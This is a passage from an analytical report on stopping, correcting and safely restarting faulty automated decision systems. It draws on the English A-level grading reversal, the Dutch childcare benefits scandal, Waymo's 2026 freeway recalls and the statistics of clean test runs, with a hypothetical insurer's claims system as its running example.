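The model had left teachers' grades unchanged in very small classes, where it had too little data. About 8 percent of independent schools' entries were in such classes, compared with less than 1 percent at sixth form colleges. The reversal ended this difference in treatment. Even so, the share of grades at A or above rose from 2019 by about 17 percentage points at independent schools and about 10 at sixth form colleges, probably partly because more students at independent schools were already near the top.

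The university admissions service, UCAS (2020), counted 160,000 students whose grades had risen. About 100,000 of them already had a place at their first choice. Of the rest, about 15,000 now met the conditions of their first-choice university, which had rejected them. *Most applicants secure university places after A-level U-turn* (McKie, 2020) reports that by 11 September, 13,050 of those 15,000 had a place at their first or second choice or at a university with similar or higher entry requirements. That figure does not show how many got into the university they had originally wanted.

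Ofqual could make the correction this quickly because a full set of alternative decisions already existed. It didn't have to re-examine any of the 718,276 A-level entries, which would have taken nearly 18,000 reviewer-days at the insurer's pace. The mistake also came to light within days, before the university term began.

The quick correction sacrificed accuracy. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how a student would do on a "good day", according to its *Executive summary* (2020), so the final grades were generous. Giving everyone the higher grade made sense when the alternative was to take a university place away from someone who had just been offered it. It also depended on having more places. The government lifted its limit on student numbers, and the most selective universities accepted about 8 percent more students after the change, according to Times Higher Education's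 *Top universities grew intake by 8 per cent after grading shift* (2020). An employer whose faulty system had rejected the best applicant could not correct its mistake this way if someone else already had the only job.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for fraud checks. The model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families and had often made them repay tens of thousands of euros, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

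The debts remained after the authority stopped using the model. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports that the authority took part of one mother's wages from 2017 to 2022, leaving her €1,359 of about €3,718 a month before tax. She did owe some of the money it reclaimed. She eventually received €197,092 in compensation, and on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state must also compensate her three children. The court called the family's situation exceptional, so the ruling does not automatically help others.

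About 69,000 people applied for redress. By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of government answers to parliament. This figure doesn't measure the model's errors, because parents also qualified if, for example, officials had stopped their benefit without looking at their individual case or had cut it over a trivial irregularity.

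The redress body gave each applicant a quick first check and then a full assessment. Recognised victims received at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment was about €40,400. About a third of all recognised victims, 14,805 parents, were not recognised in the quick check but were accepted after the full assessment. A quick check is a good way to pay obvious victims early, but an organisation should not use it to reject people permanently. The insurer's reviewers could approve a storm claim in two minutes when the damage is obvious, but they should take the full 12 minutes before refusing it again.

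Parents who objected to the result often waited much longer. Courts had set the redress body 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083 of them, or 79 percent. Financial penalties can make an unwilling organisation act, but they don't provide the staff to do the work, and in June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that they no longer worked as an incentive.

The slowest part was compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee to calculate their actual losses, which would have taken another 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government asked them to switch to routes that mostly pay standard amounts. In September 2026, the foundation running one of these routes was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete 675 to meet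 the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that in October the government was still proposing changes to the redress law, including clearer steps and deadlines.

Poor records have made it impossible to settle who should have been paid. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected this in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She argued that the old mailing records show that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent answered. Finding out would mean repeating every full assessment, which she refuses to do because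 the state has promised victims that they can keep their money. That promise probably lets some people who were never wronged keep compensation, but without it the real victims could be told to repay money again.

By the end of 2025 the operation had cost about €6.9 billion. Just over €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation, and the operation also covers debts, legal help and other support. The harm to families had grown for years before the state tried to repair it, whereas England's students had lived with their grades for four days. The insurer's situation is closer to England's if it acts in the first weeks, while most customers are still waiting for money and have not yet lost anything they cannot replace.

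### What happened after other public systems ended

The Dutch and English governments corrected far more than most organisations do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led an organisation to abandon one. In most cases where the algorithm had been in use, it found no sign that the owner had reconsidered past decisions. Employers did not revisit rejected applications, for example, and a child welfare agency did not reopen closed investigations. Most owners also paid no compensation.

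Even a successful lawsuit may help only the people who brought it. Arkansas used an algorithm that severely cut some disabled people's home care hours. The state paid three of them $460,000 in a settlement, while hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. In Idaho, by contrast, a settlement guaranteed that people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut would keep their original budgets. Johnson and colleagues relied on public material, so they could have missed corrections that an organisation made quietly, though a correction that reached everyone affected would be hard to keep quiet.

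The reasons these systems end may help explain why so little is done afterwards. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled, paused or banned. Doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical reporting in 24 and legal action in 19. Many cases had several causes. The researchers found the systems through experts and public documents, so those that ended without controversy are probably missing.

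Public bodies had already put 31 of the 61 systems into use. Legal challenges or government reviews helped end 18 of those, so the organisation was often defending itself when it stopped using the system. Admitting that past decisions were wrong could cost it money, and cancelling the system may end the bad publicity even if those decisions are never corrected. Australia's automated debt system, known as Robodebt, sent people incorrect demands for nearly four years despite critical reviews, and left them to prove that they owed nothing.

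A cancelled system may also have made the same mistakes for other customers. Johnson and colleagues describe a company that sold crime-prediction software. Some US cities ended their contracts, but the company still had dozens of others, and it changed its name a month after the Los Angeles police dropped its product. If the insurer rents its claims system, it should tell the developer exactly which claims went wrong and when, because other insurers may also have storm claims to reopen.

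## Deciding when to switch the system back on

Suppose the insurer's engineers report that they have repaired the storm fault. No earlier version was sound enough to restore, so people are still deciding the 600 northern home claims that arrive each day, half of them storm claims. The insurer must decide whether to return those claims to the repaired version. As with the decision to stop, the evidence is incomplete and a mistake in either direction does harm. But the insurer now has time to gather evidence, and it knows which claims to test.

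### Waymo's freeway restrictions

Waymo restricted its driverless cars' freeway driving in April, May and November 2026. Its cars drove into closed lanes again after each of the first two restrictions. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers much of the early history. The recall was a software update, so no car had to go to a garage.

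| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass signs for closed ramps and enter planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has found and addressed the causes |
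| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | All the recalled cars receive the repaired software, and freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides resume, first in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the cars' operating limits to keep them away from closed lanes |
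| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops public freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars, with no final repair yet |

None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that three cars entered a construction zone on 5 November (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), but Waymo's own recall report puts a three-car incident on 9 November (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). There may have been two such incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. If Waymo's date is right, the limits it introduced on 6 November failed within three days.

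The department also cited a 6 November incident in which a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The department's spokesperson stressed that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order applied only in California, but Waymo chose to stop public freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too. It continued to test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

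### What the July restart had shown

The June repair helped the cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let its remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Company officials said they had used simulation and testing during the break, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

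Waymo resumed freeway driving about five weeks before it reopened freeway rides to the public, and riders then had to join a list and wait for approval (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). But *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Bay Area freeways were due to follow Phoenix within days. A few days of public rides in one city could reveal a frequent fault but probably not a rare one.

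By the end of July, Waymo had shown that every recalled car had the new software and that its cars had driven on freeways again for a month with no publicly reported incursion into a closed lane. But it had not published how many closed lanes those cars had encountered, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the repair worked or the cars had rarely needed it. The cars' exposure to closed lanes also grew afterwards, as public rides resumed and Waymo added Austin's freeways in September.

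Waymo's explanation of the cause was also imprecise. In its report, the company blamed the May incidents on cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The cars in April had passed ramp signs, the cars in May had driven between cones, and one car in November tried to get round the police. These may be separate faults, or they could be forms of one broader weakness in handling temporary changes to how roads work. If so, a repair aimed only at the latest form would leave the others.

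Counting the cars that have received a software update shows only that the update was installed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had received an update by the time Waymo filed the report in December 2025. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA began asking in November 2026 whether the update had failed, and that most of the violations it was examining had happened after Waymo said the repair was in place.

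### Floods and temporary limits

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its weather rules and the cars' maps the same day to restrict service at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It decided on a recall four days later. It reported the recall, which covered 3,791 cars, on 6 May, while it was still developing the final repair. NHTSA replied that the report lacked a remedy and required Waymo to amend the report.

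In May, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. This suggests the April limits were too loose.

Waymo could set those limits within hours because it did not have to repair the software first. But such limits protect people only if the operator can predict where the danger will be. Waymo had trouble predicting this on 6 November, when it tried to keep cars away from closed lanes while still letting them use freeways. An operator that cannot predict the dangerous conditions has to suspend more of the system's use until the repair is ready.

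Temporary limits also make it easy to confuse resuming a service with lifting a restriction. A taxi company can reasonably resume service when the roads are dry, even if its cars still mishandle floods. It should keep the weather limits until it has tested the repair in flood conditions, because a month of driving on dry roads doesn't show whether the repair works.

### Conditions for a restart

The insurer should first require an explanation that covers all the known cases. If the engineers blame an incorrect summary of the storm policy, that error should explain all 900 decisions that the fault changed, why the trouble began when it did, and why it stayed in the north. If it explains only 700 of the decisions, another fault may have changed the other 200.

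The engineers can then run the repaired version on the 3,000 northern storm claims from the ten faulty days. They should set some of these aside before they begin the repair, because a system can learn to handle the examples its builders used and still fail on new ones. They also need to test variants, such as claims with "storm" changed to "gale", the house moved to another region, or wind damage combined with a burst pipe. Variants of the April incidents might have included a lane closed by cones instead of a ramp closed by a sign.

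The engineers then test the system on copies of current claims, as they would before a launch, while people decide the real ones. The claims are new to the engineers, but the trial does not show what happens after a decision, such as whether the system can handle a customer sending more photographs after a refusal. Waymo's tests with a specialist behind the wheel show what happens after the car makes a choice, but they depend on the specialist taking over in time.

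If that trial goes well, the insurer can send a tenth of the northern home claims, or 60 a day, back to the system and have reviewers check each decision before the letter goes out. About 30 of the 60 are storm claims, so in ten days the repaired version would decide about 300 of them and, at its normal error rate of 1 percent, get about three wrong.

Before this stage begins, the insurer should decide what would make it stop the system again. It could stop if the version gets nine of those storm claims wrong in ten days. Chance alone would produce that many errors in fewer than one in 200 such periods, whereas the original fault would produce about nine on the first day. The insurer should also stop if it confirms even one refusal from the original cause, since that would show the repair is incomplete. The people who have been deciding the claims should stay available throughout, so that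 a second stop causes little disruption.

Someone other than the team that wants the feature back should make the final decision. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles now decides when Waymo can restart, and it wants evidence that the company's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter notes that it has given no timetable. In the other states, Waymo stopped voluntarily and can apparently restart on its own judgment. At the insurer, the engineers could present their evidence to the claims manager, who would decide without needing their agreement.

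The manager does not need to be certain. People get 3 percent of the 600 northern home claims wrong, which is 18 a day. A properly repaired system would get six wrong, but one that still had the fault would get 96 wrong. If p is the probability that the fault remains, the system makes fewer mistakes than people on average when

96p + 6(1 − p) < 18, or p < 13 percent.

Suppose that one in five repairs of this kind fails. Before any test, the chance that this repair failed is 20 percent, so people should keep deciding the claims. If a test catches 19 out of 20 failed repairs and passes every good one, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 percent, which is easily low enough to switch the system back on. A test with no storm claims leaves the chance of failure at 20 percent. The calculation includes mistakes but not delays, so a long wait for human decisions would be a reason to accept a somewhat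 higher risk.

### The arithmetic of clean trials

The 3/n limit that applies to tests of a filter also applies to tests of a repair. If the system fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of producing such a clean result.

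| What the insurer wants to show | Correct decisions needed, with no errors | Reviewer-days of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 |
| Error rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 |
| Error rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 750 |

If reviewers find one error, the insurer would need to extend the test to about 4,700 decisions, or nearly 120 reviewer-days, to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

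The claims system normally gets 1 percent of claims wrong, so it would make about 30 errors in 3,000 decisions and could not pass the middle test if every kind of error counted. The insurer should instead apply the test to one serious error that the repair was meant to eliminate, such as refusing a storm claim because of the original fault. It can judge the other errors by comparing their rate with the normal one.

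The trial on copied claims greatly reduces the amount of checking needed. Reviewers are already deciding 300 northern storm claims a day, so after ten days there will be 3,000 human decisions to compare with the system's. A sound version would disagree with the reviewers on about 120 of them. A second reviewer could settle those disagreements in three days, instead of the 75 it would take to check every claim again. Checking only the disagreements would miss any claim that the system and the first reviewer both got wrong, so the second reviewer should also check a sample of the claims on which the system and the first reviewer agreed.

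These numbers mean little if the trials omit the conditions that caused the harm. In the weeks of the storm fault, 3,000 claims chosen at random would have included about 100 northern storm claims. Even if the repaired version handled all of those without showing the fault, the fault could still affect up to 3 percent of such claims. If the insurer drew its 3,000 claims from a calm month, they might include no storm claims, and the unrepaired version would do as well as the repaired one.

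The same mistake is easy to make with driverless cars. Suppose a car meets a closed lane on one freeway trip in 1,000. After 100,000 trips in which no car entered a closed lane, the company could put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000 trips. But only 100 of those trips tested the repair, so the cars could still be entering up to 3 percent of the closed lanes they meet. If roadworks then tripled, failures per trip would triple too, without any change in the software. A useful safety case would therefore state how many closures of each kind the cars had met and how many they had entered.

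The trials must also be independent. If 100 cars pass the same row of cones on the same night, they provide little more evidence than one car, because whatever made the first succeed probably helped the rest. Similarly, 300 claims from one storm may all use the same policy wording and describe the same kind of damage. The insurer should include claims from several storms, even if it has to use old claims.

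### The pressure to restart early

The cost of a suspension and the pressure to end it grow each week. Without freeways, Waymo's routes in California change, which could make rides longer and affect how their prices compare with Uber's or Lyft's, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Philip Koopman, who had criticised Waymo's handling of the San Francisco blackout, called airport trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" in a remark that WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reprints. Waymo could still earn money on ordinary streets, where it was providing more than half a million trips a week.

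There is no public evidence that this pressure shortened Waymo's summer pause. Public riders were off the freeways for about ten weeks, which does not look hasty. Pressure can also affect a restart even if nobody chooses to ignore the evidence, because a team that expects good news may blame a failed test on the test rather than the system.

A faulty version can pass a test by chance if it is allowed repeated attempts. A version that wrongly refuses 1 in 1,000 storm claims has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 of them without an error. If the engineers make a trivial change after each failure and try again with new claims, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 23 percent. The insurer should record every attempt, including the failures, and require an explanation of each error before the next attempt.

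The reviewers may also want the system back. The extra claims have tired them, and tired people are poor judges of whether a machine's answer is good enough. The insurer can reduce this pressure by bringing in reserve staff, which costs much less than a second failure. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused and then reopened will not easily forgive another wrong decision.

### Stops that nobody ends

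A temporary stop can also continue after the reason for it has gone. If the insurer's system is properly repaired but people keep handling the 600 northern home claims, they make 12 more mistakes a day than the system would, or more than 4,000 a year. Hardly anyone will complain, because nobody can prove that the system would have avoided any particular mistake.

Vague conditions make it more likely that a stop will drag on. Waymo's May restriction was to last until the company had identified the causes and "appropriately addressed" them. California's order lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions". Neither condition includes a number or a date, so an operator in a hurry can interpret it generously and a cautious official can keep asking for more. Google's pause on Gemini's images of people lasted six months, and a published test would have made it easier to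 judge whether it needed to last that long.

The insurer should give every suspension a measurable end condition and a review date, such as 30 days after it begins. On that date, the manager must restart the system, extend the suspension with written reasons, or withdraw the feature permanently. The system should not restart automatically on the review date, because the fault may still be there. If the suspension has lasted for months, the engineers should repeat their tests on current claims, since policies and claim forms may have changed.

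Withdrawing a feature permanently makes sense when no repair is likely to pass the tests, or when proving that a repair works would cost more than the feature is worth. Meta never brought back the public demonstration of its language model Galactica. The model made false statements because of a weakness shared by language models of the time, which no quick repair could have removed. Meta also did not need anyone to take over the model's work.

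The outcome was different at the accounting firm that dropped its asset program, because the work its accountants had to relearn in an emergency became their normal job. Training people for that work is easy to postpone while everyone expects the system to be switched back on.

If the insurer decides to leave northern home claims with people permanently, it needs 15 more reviewers, at 40 claims each. It should hire and train those reviewers and measure their error rate as it would measure the system's. It should also let the original 25 return to their usual load, because they could sustain the extra work for only a few weeks.
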